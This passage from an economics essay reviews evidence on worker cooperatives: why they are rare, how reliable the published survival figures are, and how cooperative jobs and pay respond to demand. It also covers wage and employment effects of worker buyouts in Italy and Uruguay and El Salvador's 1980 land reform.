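Olsen discounts weak work incentives, underinvestment and slow collective decisions as explanations for why cooperatives are rare, because these should make cooperatives fail sooner. The two explanations that remain are that workers lack wealth and credit, and that they take a large risk by putting their savings into the firm that pays their wages.

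Ordinary survival rates could still hide a real disadvantage. If starting a cooperative is hard, the groups that manage it are probably more capable and committed than the average founder, which could offset the disadvantage. Underinvestment might also keep a firm small without forcing it to close. And cooperatives may choose safer industries. Monteiro and Stewart (2012), in *Scale, Scope and Survival*, found that Portuguese cooperatives had lower rates of both entry and exit than capitalist firms, which is consistent with a shortage of new cooperatives, but also that they favored industries with relatively low risk and high market power.

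### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

Advocates often say that 80 percent of cooperatives survive their first five years, compared with 44 percent of other businesses. *Co-operative Business Survival* (2019), from the British trade body Co-operatives UK, attributes these figures to the 2018 edition of the organisation's annual report. According to New Start's *Co-operatives more resilient than business start-ups* (2018), that edition reported that 96, 91 and 87 percent of cooperatives survived for one, two and three years, compared with 93, 76 and 61 percent of other companies.

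These figures cover British cooperatives of every kind, few of which are worker cooperatives. Co-operatives UK's *Co-operative and Mutual Economy 2025* (2025) counts 7,391 cooperatives, of which 372, or 5 percent, are owned by their workers. Social clubs and trade unions are by far the largest group, at 2,369, and there are also 802 housing cooperatives and 513 farming ones. Worker cooperatives might make up a larger share of new cooperatives than of existing ones, but the survival rate would still mostly reflect other organizations, such as social clubs, which can carry on for years with a few volunteers and almost no income.

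The two sides of the comparison also define survival differently. Co-operatives UK generally counts a cooperative as open until it leaves the official register, though it sometimes corrects the closure date when it learns that one has stopped trading. In the UK Office for National Statistics' *Five-year business survival rate*, a business survives only if it has employees or turnover during the fifth calendar year after its birth. A dormant cooperative could therefore count as a survivor when a dormant company would not.

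The cooperative figure also varies from year to year. Co-operatives UK's *Co-op resilience revealed in Co‑op Economy 2020 report* (2020) gives 76 percent, up from 72 percent the year before, and the 2025 edition gives 82 percent, compared with 39 percent for other businesses.

A student dissertation, O'Sullivan's *Are Worker Cooperatives in the UK Liable to the Issue of Adolescence?*, has the same problem. It puts survival among British "worker cooperatives" at about 80 percent, using Co-operatives UK data on 3,287 cooperatives that opened between 2006 and 2015. Britain had only about 500 or 600 worker cooperatives at the time, so the data almost certainly cover cooperatives of all types. *Co-op Survival Rates in British Columbia* reports that 66.6 percent of new cooperatives in the province survived five years, against roughly 40 percent of businesses. That figure also covers cooperatives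 in general, and the businesses in the comparison opened in 1984 and 1993.

For worker cooperatives in Britain, the groups from 1975–81 and 1982–83 in Olsen's table are better evidence, but they conflict. More recently, the number of British worker cooperatives fell from 400 in 2020 to 366 in 2024, as too few were started to replace those that closed, and then rose to 372 in 2025.

### When people start cooperatives

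Economists have long suspected that workers form more cooperatives when times are bad. A worker who has lost a job, or expects to, gives up less by starting a cooperative. Perotin (2006), in *Entry, exit, and the business cycle*, found that more cooperatives opened in France during hard times.

Hard times don't always explain why cooperatives are founded. Olsen recounts a test of whether high unemployment, stagnant incomes or strikes led people to found American cooperatives before 1969. None of the three explained much, except for cooperatives founded during the Great Depression. Similar theories failed in Israel, and the largest American wave came in the late 1970s, when unemployment was falling.

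American worker cooperatives were founded in bursts, two of which had a sponsor. These two bursts suggest that a sponsor can increase foundings without producing firms that last. In the 1880s people started about 275 worker cooperatives, and Olsen credits about 200 of them to the Knights of Labor, a national labor organization. When the Knights declined, foundings fell to about 55 a decade. In the 1930s federal money supported between 225 and 250 "self-help" cooperatives with more than 12,000 members. The money stopped in 1938, and all of these cooperatives seem to have disappeared by the end of the Second World War.

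The wave of the 1970s had no such sponsor. By 1980 the United States had at least 750 to 1,000 worker cooperatives, most of them small and less than ten years old. About 70 percent of their money came from members, friends and family. Most were in trade and social services, whereas earlier cooperatives had been manufacturers. In 2011 American retail firms had about $80,000 of capital per worker and manufacturers about $193,000, which helps explain why people with little money would open a shop rather than a factory.

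Existing cooperatives may make new ones easier to start. According to O'Sullivan's summary of Perotin's French results, entry and survival both improved as cooperatives became more common in an area, until competition began to hurt. Where cooperatives are common, lenders and customers understand them, and founders have examples to copy. Scarcity therefore perpetuates itself, because founders in areas with few cooperatives have to explain the idea from the beginning.

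### The founder's problem

Suppose someone has an idea for a firm with ten workers that would earn €100,000 a year after paying everyone a normal wage and covering the cost of capital. If the founder owns the firm, they keep the whole €100,000. If the founder sets it up as a cooperative and the ten members share the profit equally, the founder gets €10,000. Even if the cooperative were 20 percent more profitable, the founder would get only €12,000, which is €88,000 a year less than they would earn as sole owner.

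Avner Ben-Ner, an economist whom Olsen quotes, concluded in 1988 that a self-interested entrepreneur will not start a worker-owned firm when a capitalist one is possible. This argument doesn't depend on cooperatives being inefficient. It also explains why good survival rates don't lead more people to start cooperatives, because the benefits of a lasting firm go mostly to people other than the founder.

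In principle the founder could charge for membership. If each of the nine others paid a fair price for a tenth of the future profits, the founder would lose nothing by sharing. But few workers could afford this, and markets in memberships are rare. Most cooperatives now are probably started by people who have other reasons to share, because they want to work among equals or need partners' savings and skills.

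Olsen lists further obstacles to founding a firm as a group, taken from the economist Gregory Dow. Someone has to find people with the right mix of skills who all believe in the same project and are free to join it. They must negotiate the rules, raise the money and buy the equipment. A single owner can settle most of this alone and then hire.

Risk is a less convincing explanation. In Olsen's simple model, *n* members put up capital *k* and share a yearly profit *π*. After *t* years each has received *tπ*/*n*, which covers the initial stake of *k*/*n* if *π*/*k* is at least 1/*t*. If a new firm is expected to last five years, its yearly profit must therefore be at least 20 percent of the capital. But *n* cancels out, so a lone entrepreneur faces the same condition. Risk deters cooperatives more only if it hurts their members more. It may, because a member can lose both savings and a job.

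### Why workers rarely try

Employees would share the gains from a cooperative, yet they seldom organize one themselves. The founder's problem doesn't explain this, because it concerns people with a business idea. Schwartz (2012), in *Where Did Mill Go Wrong?*, argues that employees face a collective action problem. Worker control is a public good for the workforce, so everyone benefits from it, including those who did nothing to bring it about.

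A cooperative might bring each of ten workers a gain of €5,000 and take €20,000 worth of effort to organize. Together they would gain €50,000, so founding it is well worth the effort. No worker would organize it alone, though, because that means putting in €20,000 worth of effort to gain €5,000. If all ten share the work equally, each comes out €3,000 ahead. But anyone who leaves the work to the other nine still gets the full €5,000, and if all ten reason this way, the cooperative is never founded.

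Schwartz adds that people tend to like what is familiar, and most workers have never seen a cooperative, so the form's rarity makes it less attractive and keeps it rare. Better laws or subsidies could help, but campaigning for them is also a public good and faces the same difficulty.

One objection is that founders can refuse to admit anyone who didn't help, or charge latecomers a joining fee, so the benefit is no longer free to all. This weakens the argument when a small group starts a new firm, and small groups are the ones that mostly succeed. The objection has less force when the employees of an existing company want to take it over, since they can't easily exclude colleagues who already work there.

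Yet converting an existing company should in other respects be easier than founding a cooperative. The firm's assets can serve as collateral for a loan, and the founder can be paid for the idea through the sale price. The risk is also lower. Half of the American establishments that reach five years last another 12, so by Olsen's formula the required profit falls from 20 percent of the capital to about 8 percent. Federal law also lets owners defer capital gains tax if they sell to an ESOP or an eligible worker cooperative. According to Olsen, owners and employees have used such incentives to create thousands of majority employee-owned companies through ESOPs, which employ more than a million people, but almost no worker cooperatives.

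Something similar is happening in Britain, where a 2014 law gave tax breaks to owners who sell to an employee ownership trust. Co-operatives UK reports that the number of employee-owned businesses rose by 31.5 percent in 2024, to 2,337, and that about 90 percent of the new ones use such trusts. Neither a trust nor an ESOP has to give each worker a vote. Tax relief has evidently persuaded many owners to sell to their employees, but far fewer to give them control. Olsen leaves open why so few of these sales produce cooperatives. One possibility is that the owner usually arranges the sale, and the owner and managers may prefer a form that leaves them in charge.

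## Do their workers get steadier jobs or better pay?

In Italy, Uruguay and France, worker cooperatives have usually offered steadier jobs but less stable pay than conventional firms. There is no good evidence that they pay better on average, though some studies leave out part of what members earn.

### Cutting jobs or cutting pay

Suppose a firm has ten workers who each earn €30,000 a year. Its annual revenue is €500,000, of which it spends €200,000 on materials and €300,000 on pay, leaving no profit. If demand falls by 10 percent, revenue drops to €450,000 and spending on materials to €180,000, which leaves €270,000 for pay. If the firm dismisses one worker, that person loses €30,000 a year and the other nine lose nothing. If it keeps everyone and cuts pay by 10 percent, each worker loses €3,000. If the firm had made a profit before the fall, its owners could also absorb some of the loss.

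Employees of a conventional firm have good reason to distrust a pay cut, because managers know more about the firm's finances and could exaggerate its troubles to raise profits. Magne and Pérotin (2026), in *When workers get to choose*, cite this as a reason such employees rarely accept lower pay to save jobs. Members of a cooperative make the decision themselves, and if the trouble turns out to be smaller than they feared, they can still share the money they gave up. Industry-wide union agreements can also stop a conventional firm from cutting wages, so it cuts jobs instead.

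Members may also vote for a pay cut because they dislike risk. If all ten workers are equally likely to be the one laid off, each has a one-in-ten chance of losing €30,000, an expected loss of €3,000. The pay cut also costs each worker €3,000, but most people would rather accept that certain loss than risk losing their whole income.

This argument fails if everyone knows who would be dismissed. If it would be the newest recruit, the other nine are each €3,000 better off with the dismissal and can outvote the recruit. If the recruit is a hired employee rather than a member, they can't vote on it.

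### How jobs and pay respond to demand

*Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi, 2006) links Italian company accounts to social security records for 1982 to 1994. It covers almost 13,000 workers a year, 2 to 4 percent of them in cooperatives. It measures changes in demand by how far each firm's sales were above or below the level predicted from its usual sales and the trend in its industry and region.

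When sales were 10 percent higher than predicted, pay was about 1 percent higher in cooperatives and 0.3 to 0.5 percent higher in conventional firms. Employment was about 2.5 percent higher in cooperatives and almost 4 percent higher in conventional firms. If the same pattern holds when sales fall, a conventional firm with 100 workers would cut about four jobs after a 10 percent drop. A cooperative of the same size would cut two or three jobs and lower everyone's pay by about 1 percent. Real cooperatives are therefore very different from the example in which everyone keeps their job and shares the loss.

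The finding on pay is more reliable than the finding on jobs. The employment estimates hold wages constant, although in theory wages and jobs move together in a cooperative. When Pencavel and colleagues analyzed cooperatives alone and left wages out, a 10 percent change in sales went with a 5 percent change in employment. They gave no matching figure for conventional firms, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in job stability would remain if wages were not held constant.

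Capital, meaning land, buildings, equipment and patents, rose by about 2 percent in both cooperatives and conventional firms when sales were 10 percent higher than predicted. Cooperatives were more likely than conventional firms to have very little capital per worker for their industry, but also more likely to have a great deal.

A later Italian study, *Can worker cooperatives stabilize employment during recession*, also found that cooperatives lost fewer jobs and cut wages more than conventional firms when demand fell. Their profitability and equity ratio (the share of assets financed with their own capital) also fell further, so members seem to have protected jobs partly by running down the firm's financial cushion. When demand rose, cooperatives in construction and less knowledge-intensive services, which make up more than 70 percent of Italian worker cooperatives, increased employment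 by more than conventional firms did, but not wages, apparently because members preferred creating jobs to raising their own pay.

Burdín and Dean's *New evidence on wages and employment in worker cooperatives* (2009) follows every worker cooperative in Uruguay, along with comparable conventional firms, from April 1996 to December 2005, which included the recession of 1999–2002. It finds that the two types of firm may respond very differently to changes in prices and the wider economy. The results broadly agree with those from Italy and from American plywood cooperatives.

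But a survey of all Uruguayan worker cooperatives by Alves, Burdín and colleagues found that both employment and wages varied less in cooperatives than in conventional firms of similar size and industry. Cooperatives' wages could respond strongly to each swing in demand and still be steady overall if those swings were smaller than the ones conventional firms faced.

Magne and Pérotin dealt with this problem by using a panel of all French employers and their employees to compare how cooperatives and conventional firms responded to the same change in demand. Cooperatives again had steadier employment and more variable pay, but the steadier employment mainly benefited men and people in low-skill jobs. Low-skill workers may benefit more because conventional firms tend to dismiss them first, as they are easier to replace. That doesn't explain why women gained less.

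### Are hired employees protected too?

Members could protect their own jobs by hiring non-member employees in good times and dismissing them in bad times. García-Louzao (2019), in *Essays on Job Mobility*, tested whether this happened in Spain between 2005 and 2016. Unemployment there rose from 7.9 percent in 2007 to 26.9 percent in 2013, so the period was a severe test. He compared non-member employees at 7,116 cooperative workplaces with employees at 458,497 conventional ones. The study later became a journal article, *Employment and Wages over the Business Cycle in Worker-Owned Firms* (2021).

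The table shows what happened, on average, when the national unemployment rate in the previous year was one percentage point higher.

| Outcome | Conventional firms | Cooperatives |
|---|---|---|
| Employees per workplace | −1.4% | −0.4% |
| Employees per workplace, outside construction | −1.1% | −0.4% |
| Yearly earnings per employee | −0.9% | −0.9% |
| Daily pay, adjusted to full-time hours | −0.6% | −0.6% |
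| Working hours | −0.2% | −0.1% |

The hired employees had steadier jobs without larger pay cuts. Their pay probably moved in the same way as pay at conventional firms because the same labor law and union agreements cover both groups. García-Louzao suggests that cooperatives protect jobs because of their social aims, even if this means lower profits. If so, the members bear the cost through smaller dividends or lower pay, but the study excludes members, so it can't confirm this.

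Cooperatives had this advantage for only part of the crisis. Between 2008 and 2010, when a housing bubble burst, conventional firms lost 13 percent of their jobs and cooperatives barely 6 percent, partly because few cooperatives were in construction. Between 2011 and 2013, during the euro debt crisis, cooperatives lost 9 percent and conventional firms 6 percent. García-Louzao also estimated a smaller difference in job stability after accounting for each industry's own good and bad years.

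A more serious problem is that he identified cooperatives by a letter in their tax number, and consumer and credit cooperatives have the same letter. Because Spanish law limits how much hired labor a worker cooperative can use, these other cooperatives may make up much of the sample.

The evidence from Uruguay on hired employees is contradictory. According to García-Louzao's summary, Burdín and Dean found that hired employees had steadier employment in cooperatives than in conventional firms, with no significant difference in how their wages responded. But he also cites a 2016 study by Alves, Burdín and Dean in which only members had steadier jobs, and hired employees joined and left cooperatives more often than conventional firms. It is still unclear whether members usually extend their job security to the people they hire.

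### Do cooperatives pay less?

Theory doesn't predict whether cooperatives or conventional firms pay more. Members can keep the profit that would otherwise go to investors, but they may accept lower pay in return for a secure job and a say in how the firm is run. Italian cooperatives were also free to pay less than the union minimum during the years Pencavel and colleagues studied.

One study's best-known result is that workers earned 14 percent less in cooperatives than in conventional firms, even with labor dividends included. The estimate comes from people who moved between the two types of firm, so lasting personal differences such as schooling do not affect it.

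However, this gap depends on the firm's debts. In their equation, cooperatives with larger long-term debt payments pay lower wages, and the 14 percent applies to a firm that pays about 30 billion lira a year. A few very large employers push the average up to that level. The average cooperative in their data paid less than 1 billion lira, and at that level the equation gives a gap of about zero. In their simpler comparisons, which adjust only for industry, region and year, cooperatives' pay is about 8 percent lower in the workers' records and less than 2 percent lower in the companies' accounts. Italian cooperatives may have paid somewhat less, but 14 percent is a poor estimate of the gap at a typical cooperative.

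In Spain, García-Louzao found that hired employees in cooperatives earned about 2 percent less per day than similar employees in conventional firms. When he followed the same people across both types of firm, the difference was close to zero.

These comparisons depend on what counts as pay. Italian workers' base wages fall by 9 percent after they buy their firm, but Benveniste found no fall in total pay once he counted labor dividends. Pencavel and colleagues also counted dividends. Dividends hardly affect the pay of the hired employees García-Louzao studied, because most go to members. Burdín and Dean used Uruguayan social security records, which may not include members' shares of the surplus.

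Wage records that omit dividends can also understate the risk that members bear. If members keep their wages fixed and let the dividend fall in a bad year, their pay will look steadier than it is.

### A first job in a cooperative

Pay in a given year is also a poor guide to how a cooperative job affects someone's career. *Employee-Owned Firms and the Careers of Young Workers* (Burdin and Garcia-Louzao, 2023) followed 214,024 people in Spain for their first 15 years of work. All of them reached the usual graduation age for their level of education between 1984 and 2003. The study compared people whose first job was in a cooperative with those who started in a conventional firm, adjusting for gender, education, place of birth, local unemployment when they started work, and features of the first job such as skill level and industry.

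People who started their careers in a cooperative earned about 8 percent less per day over the next 15 years than those who started elsewhere. According to *How employee-owned firms shape young workers' careers*, the researchers' summary for IZA World of Labor, there was no significant gap at first, but one appeared after about two years and reached 8 percent after about eight. Those who started in a cooperative were also less likely to quit or be dismissed, from their first job or later ones, and more likely to be working in a cooperative 15 years later.

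But workers who started in a cooperative worked fewer days overall, which accounted for about a third of the gap in total earnings over the 15 years. Any extra job security they gained did not lead to more days in work.

Burdin and Garcia-Louzao think one explanation for the lower earnings may be that these workers value benefits other than pay, such as security, equality and a voice in decisions. If so, someone who earns 8 percent less may be no worse off. These workers' low quit rate is consistent with this explanation, because people who dislike their jobs tend to leave.

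A low quit rate can mean that workers are satisfied or that they have nowhere better to go. Workers in cooperatives could be stuck there if the skills they learn are useful only in cooperatives. Staying can also hold down their pay. Young workers often get raises by changing employers, and those who seldom move miss these raises. They may also have less bargaining power, because an employer has less reason to offer a raise to someone who is unlikely to leave.

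Another possibility is that people learn less in cooperatives, or that other employers assume they do. In the study, a year of experience in a cooperative added less to later wages than a year in a conventional firm. This difference shrank the longer people stayed with their current employer, but too slowly to be explained only by the employer underestimating them at first and then correcting the mistake. Yet people with more cooperative experience were no less likely to win promotion or reach top professional jobs, which is hard to explain if they had learned much less. Cooperatives may instead reward experience less because they keep pay differences narrow.

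Part of the gap may come from how income is recorded, because members of Spanish cooperatives decide how much labor income to declare for social security and tend to declare the legal minimum. The records also leave out dividends. Consistent with this, the gap was larger for people who started as members than for those who started as hired employees. It was smaller, but still present, among people who had spent at least 60 percent of the 15 years in the social security scheme for employees, because self-employment affects their figures less. The gap was larger when the comparison included only firms that the authorities classified as worker cooperatives, so consumer and credit cooperatives do not explain it.

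Burdin and Garcia-Louzao also checked whether less able people start in cooperatives. They estimated how much more or less each person earns than others, wherever they work. After they allowed for the effects of experience in each type of firm, these estimates had almost the same distribution among people who started in cooperatives and people who started in other firms. They then estimated how strongly unmeasured differences would have to affect earnings to produce the whole gap, and concluded that such differences were unlikely to explain it. Adjusting for education, gender and the first job had widened the gap, so unmeasured differences would have to work in the opposite direction from the measured ones to explain it.

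These checks are good evidence that ability does not explain most of the gap, but they tell us less about whether differences in what people want from work explain it. Someone who cares less about money may choose a cooperative at 20 and turn down a better-paid job at 30. Their pay would have grown more slowly even if they had started in a conventional firm. The lower quit rate in later jobs fits this explanation as well as it fits a lasting effect of the first employer.

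## What changes when workers take over an existing firm?

When Italian workers took over failing firms, wages fell most for the highest earners and more firms had no managers. The firms also stayed open longer than similar ones that kept conventional owners. The effect on productivity is uncertain because financial accounts are available for only 34 of the takeovers.

### Why the same firm is a better test

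Cooperatives differ from conventional firms in many ways besides who controls them. Researchers can adjust for equipment and industry, but not for things they can't measure, such as the quality of a firm's product or how much its workers trust each other.

Benveniste found that value added per worker was 29.6 percent lower in Italian cooperatives than in other firms in the same province and sector. We can't infer from this gap what would happen if a conventional firm became a cooperative.

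In a worker buyout, the workers buy a conventional firm or its assets and run it as a cooperative. Buyouts give a better idea of what worker control changes, because the business and many of its staff stay the same. But a simple before-and-after comparison would still mislead. Italian buyouts usually happen when a firm is in financial trouble and its owners want to close it, and such a firm might well have cut wages or jobs under new investors too.

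Benveniste therefore looked for conventional firms that had gone through a similar upheaval. He used social security records for 1980 to 2021 to identify new conventional firms that took at least 60 percent of their workers from a single conventional employer, which then disappeared from the records. He found 17,847 of these restructurings and, as with the buyouts, treated the old and new firms as one continuous firm.

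Next he matched each buyout with restructurings from the same year. Three years before the change, the matched firms had to be in the same fifth of firms as the bought-out firm for average wage, number of employees and hiring rate. They also had to match it on whether it was a manufacturer. He found matches for 93 buyouts, with 326 comparison firms in total.

He then used difference-in-differences, which compares changes rather than levels. Suppose the average weekly wage falls from €500 to €480 in the bought-out firms and rises from €560 to €580 in the comparison firms. The estimated effect of the buyout is the first change minus the second, or −€20 − €20 = −€40, and the initial €60 gap doesn't affect it.

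In simplified form, his equation is:

*Y* = *f* + *g* + *β*ₖ*W*

Here *Y* is the outcome for one firm in one year, usually as a logarithm so that the effects are roughly percentages. The term *f* is the firm's usual level of *Y*, and *g* is the effect of that year shared by all the firms in its matched group. *W* is 1 for a bought-out firm and 0 for the others, and *β*ₖ is the effect *k* years after the change of ownership.

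The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the buyout. Nobody can observe that, but *β*ₖ should at least be close to zero in the years before the buyout. It mostly was, and the main exception was the year just before, when employment was already lower in the firms that workers were about to take over. Benveniste thinks some people left because they knew the buyout was coming.

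Workers don't take over firms at random, however. At Cartiera Pirinoli, a paper mill that had employed 154 people, the bankruptcy trustee suggested that the workers form a cooperative after investors backed out. At the ceramics firm Greslab, an accountant suggested it to the workers, who had never heard of worker takeovers. Benveniste argues that among similar firms in trouble, chance access to information may determine which ones become cooperatives.

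But workers may step in where investors have lost interest, as at the paper mill. The bought-out firms may then have worse prospects than the comparison firms, which would bias the results. The bias could also go the other way, because workers who risk their savings on a firm presumably believe it can survive. Benveniste found no significant differences between the groups in profits, debts or length of service three years before the change, but his records don't show what investors or workers thought of a firm's future.

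### Lower wages, especially at the top

Base wages fell by about 9 percent relative to the comparison firms. The fall averaged about 10 percent from the year of the buyout to the second year after it, and 7 percent from the third to the fifth year.

Members can also receive labor dividends, which the social security records leave out. Benveniste estimated them from company accounts, which he had for 34 bought-out firms and 190 comparison firms from 1996 to 2021. He assumed that every profitable cooperative paid its workers 70 percent of its profit, up to the legal limit of 30 percent of each person's pay. On that assumption, total pay rose by 2.4 percent, which is not statistically significant.

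This figure is an upper bound, because many cooperatives pay out less. Only 43 percent of bought-out firms in the association Legacoop reported paying any labor dividend in a given year.

The 34 firms with accounts also cut base wages by about 5 percent, less than the full group did. Dividends therefore added at most about 8 percent to pay. If they added as much in all 93 firms, total pay would have been about 1 percent lower after the buyout, not 2.4 percent higher. Neither figure subtracts the severance pay, unemployment benefits and savings that workers put into the firm.

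Wages fell much more for high earners than for low earners. The table shows the effect on base wages at three points in the wage distribution of a typical bought-out firm. At the 90th percentile, a worker earns more than 90 percent of the firm's workers.

| Position in the firm | Weekly wage three years before the buyout (2015 prices) | Effect of the buyout | Effect in euros a week |
|---|---|---|---|
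| 90th percentile | €604 | −12.7% | −€77 |
| Median | €440 | −5.4% | −€24 |
| 10th percentile | €351 | −3.5% (not significant) | −€12 |

High earners leaving the firm could produce this pattern even if nobody's wage changed. To check, Benveniste looked only at people who worked in the same firm from three years before the change until two years after it. Their wages fell by about 15 percent at the 90th percentile, 9 percent at the median and 5 percent at the 10th percentile, so the cooperatives did change the pay of workers who stayed.

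In a typical buyout, the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median within the firm fell by about 8 percent. That is a little under half the size of the 17.6 percent rise in the same ratio across Italy's private sector between 1985 and 2020. Benveniste's introduction gives the share as one-third for the same period, but his figures support the larger one. The effect on national inequality is negligible because buyouts are rare.

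Giving workers a smaller say seems to have much less effect. Benveniste cites recent studies of firms where workers hold a minority of board seats or have only a right to be consulted. In those firms, the same ratio fell by at most 1.4 percent.

The evidence that pay gaps narrowed is weaker for the firms with accounts. Base wages there fell by about 8 percent at the 90th percentile and 5 percent at the median, but the difference between the two declines could be due to chance.

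Bought-out firms also became less hierarchical. Their chance of having no managers rose by 15.5 percentage points, from a starting level of about 51 percent in the comparison firms. In an earlier 2025 draft, Benveniste found no such change among workers who stayed throughout, which suggests that managers left and the cooperatives didn't replace them.

### Fewer jobs at first, but more firms still open

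Employment fell sharply and then recovered. It was about 36 percent lower than in the comparison firms in the year after the buyout, and 24 percent lower on average from the buyout year through the second year after. From the third to the fifth year the estimated difference was almost zero, although the data are consistent with anything from 16 percent fewer jobs to 20 percent more.

Benveniste believes most of the people who left chose to go. Workers who join a buyout must invest their own money in a troubled firm, and representatives of one large cooperative association say layoffs of non-managers are extremely rare in these takeovers. But the records don't distinguish people who quit from people the firm turned away.

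Workers who joined the new cooperatives may have gained job security. In the 2025 draft, which covered only 26 buyouts, people working in the new cooperatives were 12.8 percentage points more likely than workers in comparison firms to be employed two years later, whether at the same firm or elsewhere.

Five years after the change, roughly 81 percent of the buyouts were still open, compared with 68 percent of the other firms. The two groups had almost the same survival rate after one year, but the gap was 10 percentage points after three years and 13 after five. Members may avoid risks because they could lose both their jobs and their savings, and a cooperative whose pay depends partly on profit has lower costs in a bad year. Public finance for buyouts may also have helped, though other small Italian firms can get subsidized credit too.

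The employment estimates leave out jobs lost in closures, because a firm that closes drops out of the data. Since more of the conventional firms closed, the estimates probably understate how many jobs the buyouts preserved. If the conventional firms that closed were the weakest, the later comparisons also compare the buyouts with unusually strong firms.

### Productivity and investment

Value added per worker was 14 percent higher after a buyout, but this estimate is not statistically significant. The table shows the ranges of effects consistent with the data, calculated from Benveniste's standard errors.

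| Outcome per worker | Estimated effect | Range consistent with the data (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Value added | +14% | −6% to +39% |
| Sales | −12% | −26% to +5% |
| Assets | −21% | −47% to +18% |

Benveniste's sample has only 34 bought-out firms, so a real productivity difference of 10 percent in either direction would usually go undetected. He concludes that worker control narrows pay without reducing efficiency, but his results are also compatible with a modest loss of efficiency. They are weaker evidence of equal productivity than the French figures for construction, which ruled out a gap of more than about 5 percent.

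The evidence on investment is weaker still. The results are consistent with a cooperative having little more than half the assets per worker that it would have had under conventional owners. Only 14 of the 34 firms have accounts for the year just before the takeover, so the finances at that point are also unclear.

Estimates from small samples can also differ between versions of the same study. In the 2025 draft, which used 26 buyouts and 92 comparison firms, the estimated effect on value added per worker was negative and total pay was 5.3 percent lower, but neither result was significant. Sales per worker were 28.4 percent lower, compared with 12 percent lower in the 2026 version.

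Even so, the 2026 estimate is precise enough to rule out a loss as large as the 29.6 percent gap between existing cooperatives and other firms, so worker control is unlikely to have caused a loss that large in the firms that workers took over. The two results may differ partly because they cover different businesses. The 29.6 percent gap comes from cooperatives in general, while more than half of the 93 buyouts, and almost three-quarters of the 34 with accounts, were manufacturers.

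### Takeovers after bankruptcy in Uruguay

In *Worker takeovers*, Dean (2024) studied "recovered firms" in Uruguay, which are failed conventional firms that their workers restarted. These firms lasted longer than both conventional firms and other worker-managed firms, but their workers earned less than those in either group.

Dean attributes part of the lower pay to a brain drain and to the loss of skills that were useful only in the old firm. According to an earlier version of the study, *Un análisis del desempeño comparado de empresas recuperadas*, younger and better-qualified workers tended not to join the takeovers. In Italy, Benveniste similarly found in the 2025 draft that people who left bought-out firms had earned more beforehand than people who left the comparison firms.

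The Uruguayan results are less informative about the effect of worker control. Takeovers there often involve strikes, factory occupations and lawsuits, and the firms stand idle for an average of 14 months. A firm can lose customers and skilled staff in that time, regardless of who restarts it. Dean compares recovered firms with other firms in general, so the lower pay may result from the bankruptcy. Selection may also partly explain the good survival rate, because a group that stays together through months without work is probably unusually determined.

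In both countries, most of the evidence comes from firms in trouble. Workers who would otherwise lose their jobs may accept a pay cut they would refuse in a healthy company, and managers may be quicker to leave a failing one. Buyouts of healthy firms could therefore have quite different effects on pay and employment.

For *Crafting alternative work organisations*, Bretos, Ridley-Duff and Wren (2024) interviewed people over ten years at two financially sound companies that became cooperatives within Mondragon, a large group of cooperatives based in Spain's Basque Country. The new members went through conflict and dissatisfaction in the early years but later reported more autonomy at work. Many employees never became members, so they had no vote or share of the profit. In the Italian buyouts, by contrast, more than 80 percent of employees were members, according to incomplete records. Two companies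 are too few to show what usually happens, but these cases suggest that a change of owner doesn't quickly change how people work together.

### Land reform in El Salvador

Montero (2021), in *Cooperative Property Rights and Development*, studied a 1980 land reform in El Salvador. The military government seized the estates of anyone who owned more than 500 hectares in total and turned them into cooperatives run by the people who already worked there. Because the government made the choice, this case largely avoids the selection problem in Italy and Uruguay, where workers chose to take over their firms.

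The limit applied to an owner's total holdings, so a 300-hectare estate was supposed to become a cooperative if its owner had another of the same size, but not if it was the owner's only land. Montero could therefore compare similar estates whose owners were just above or just below the limit. The government planned the reform in secret and had already frozen land sales, so owners had little chance to get below the limit. The rule wasn't applied in every case, but estates whose owners were above the limit were about 75 percentage points more likely to be seized.

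By 2007, estates above the limit used 59 percentage points less of their land for cash crops such as sugarcane and coffee, and 42 points more for staples such as maize and beans. Their maize yields were higher by about a third of the sample average. Their sugarcane yields were lower by almost half of the sample average, and their coffee yields were also lower. Bean yields did not differ significantly.

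Montero explains the pattern by what members can share. Sugarcane and coffee go through central processing, so a cooperative can measure each member's output and pool some of the proceeds. Members can hide or eat their maize, so they keep what they grow. If members pool a share *t* of their cash crops, each one earns:

pay = (1 − *t*) × own output + *t* × average output

Suppose three members grow sugarcane worth $60, $90 and $210, an average of $120. If they pool half and share it equally, the lowest earner gets $90 and the middle one $105. Both gain, so they can outvote the third. But each member now keeps only 67 cents of every extra dollar of sugarcane they grow, and all of any extra maize, so they have reason to put more effort into maize.

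Landowners, too, weaken the incentive to work by keeping part of the cash crop, so in theory either kind of estate could be more productive overall. Montero estimates that revenue per hectare was about 30 percent lower on estates above the limit, but the data are consistent with anything from 64 percent lower to 49 percent higher, so it's unclear which kind is more productive.

The results for individual crops also come from small samples: each yield estimate uses between 37 and 61 estates. The estimated shortfall in coffee yields is larger than the average yield in the sample, so its size is unreliable. The direction of the sugarcane and maize results is more useful because it fits the theory.

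Montero also reported that cooperative workers had higher and more equal incomes, but this result is unreliable. In a comment on the paper, Kjelsrud, Kotsadam and Rogeberg (2023) found that three-quarters of the worker observations were duplicates. Many measures of inequality within an estate used data on only one person, which makes inequality zero by definition. After the three researchers corrected the data and required at least five workers per estate, as Montero had said he did, only one observation remained above the 500-hectare limit. The errors did not affect the crop results. Montero published an *Erratum* (2023) in the same issue as the comment.

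The farm workers in El Salvador didn't have to organize a takeover or risk their savings, so some of the new cooperatives probably had less committed members than a voluntary buyout would. Their results therefore can't be used to predict how productive an Italian factory would be under worker control. But the reasoning about votes may apply more widely. In the 2025 draft, Benveniste used a similar model to explain why pay differences narrow after a buyout. If the median worker earns less than the average, a majority gains from sharing more equally. By Montero's argument, more equal sharing should reduce effort most where a firm can easily measure and pool what each person produces.

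## Do members gain by keeping the firm small?

Members of a profitable cooperative can lose income when someone new joins, because the newcomer takes a full share of the surplus. In theory, this could keep cooperatives small, or even make them shrink when business improves. American plywood cooperatives kept their workforce almost constant when prices rose, while conventional mills added workers. A cooperative can grow by hiring people without making them members, and a few have gradually turned into conventional firms this way.

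### Why a higher price could shrink a cooperative

The economist Benjamin Ward made the argument in 1958, in *The Firm in Illyria*, an article about Yugoslavia, where workers ran state-owned firms. He assumed that members want the highest possible income per head:

*y* = (*pQ* − *F*)/*L*

Here *p* is the price of the product, *Q* is output, *L* is the number of members and *F* is a fixed cost, such as rent, that doesn't depend on the firm's size. A conventional firm instead maximizes total profit, which is *pQ* − *F* minus wages.

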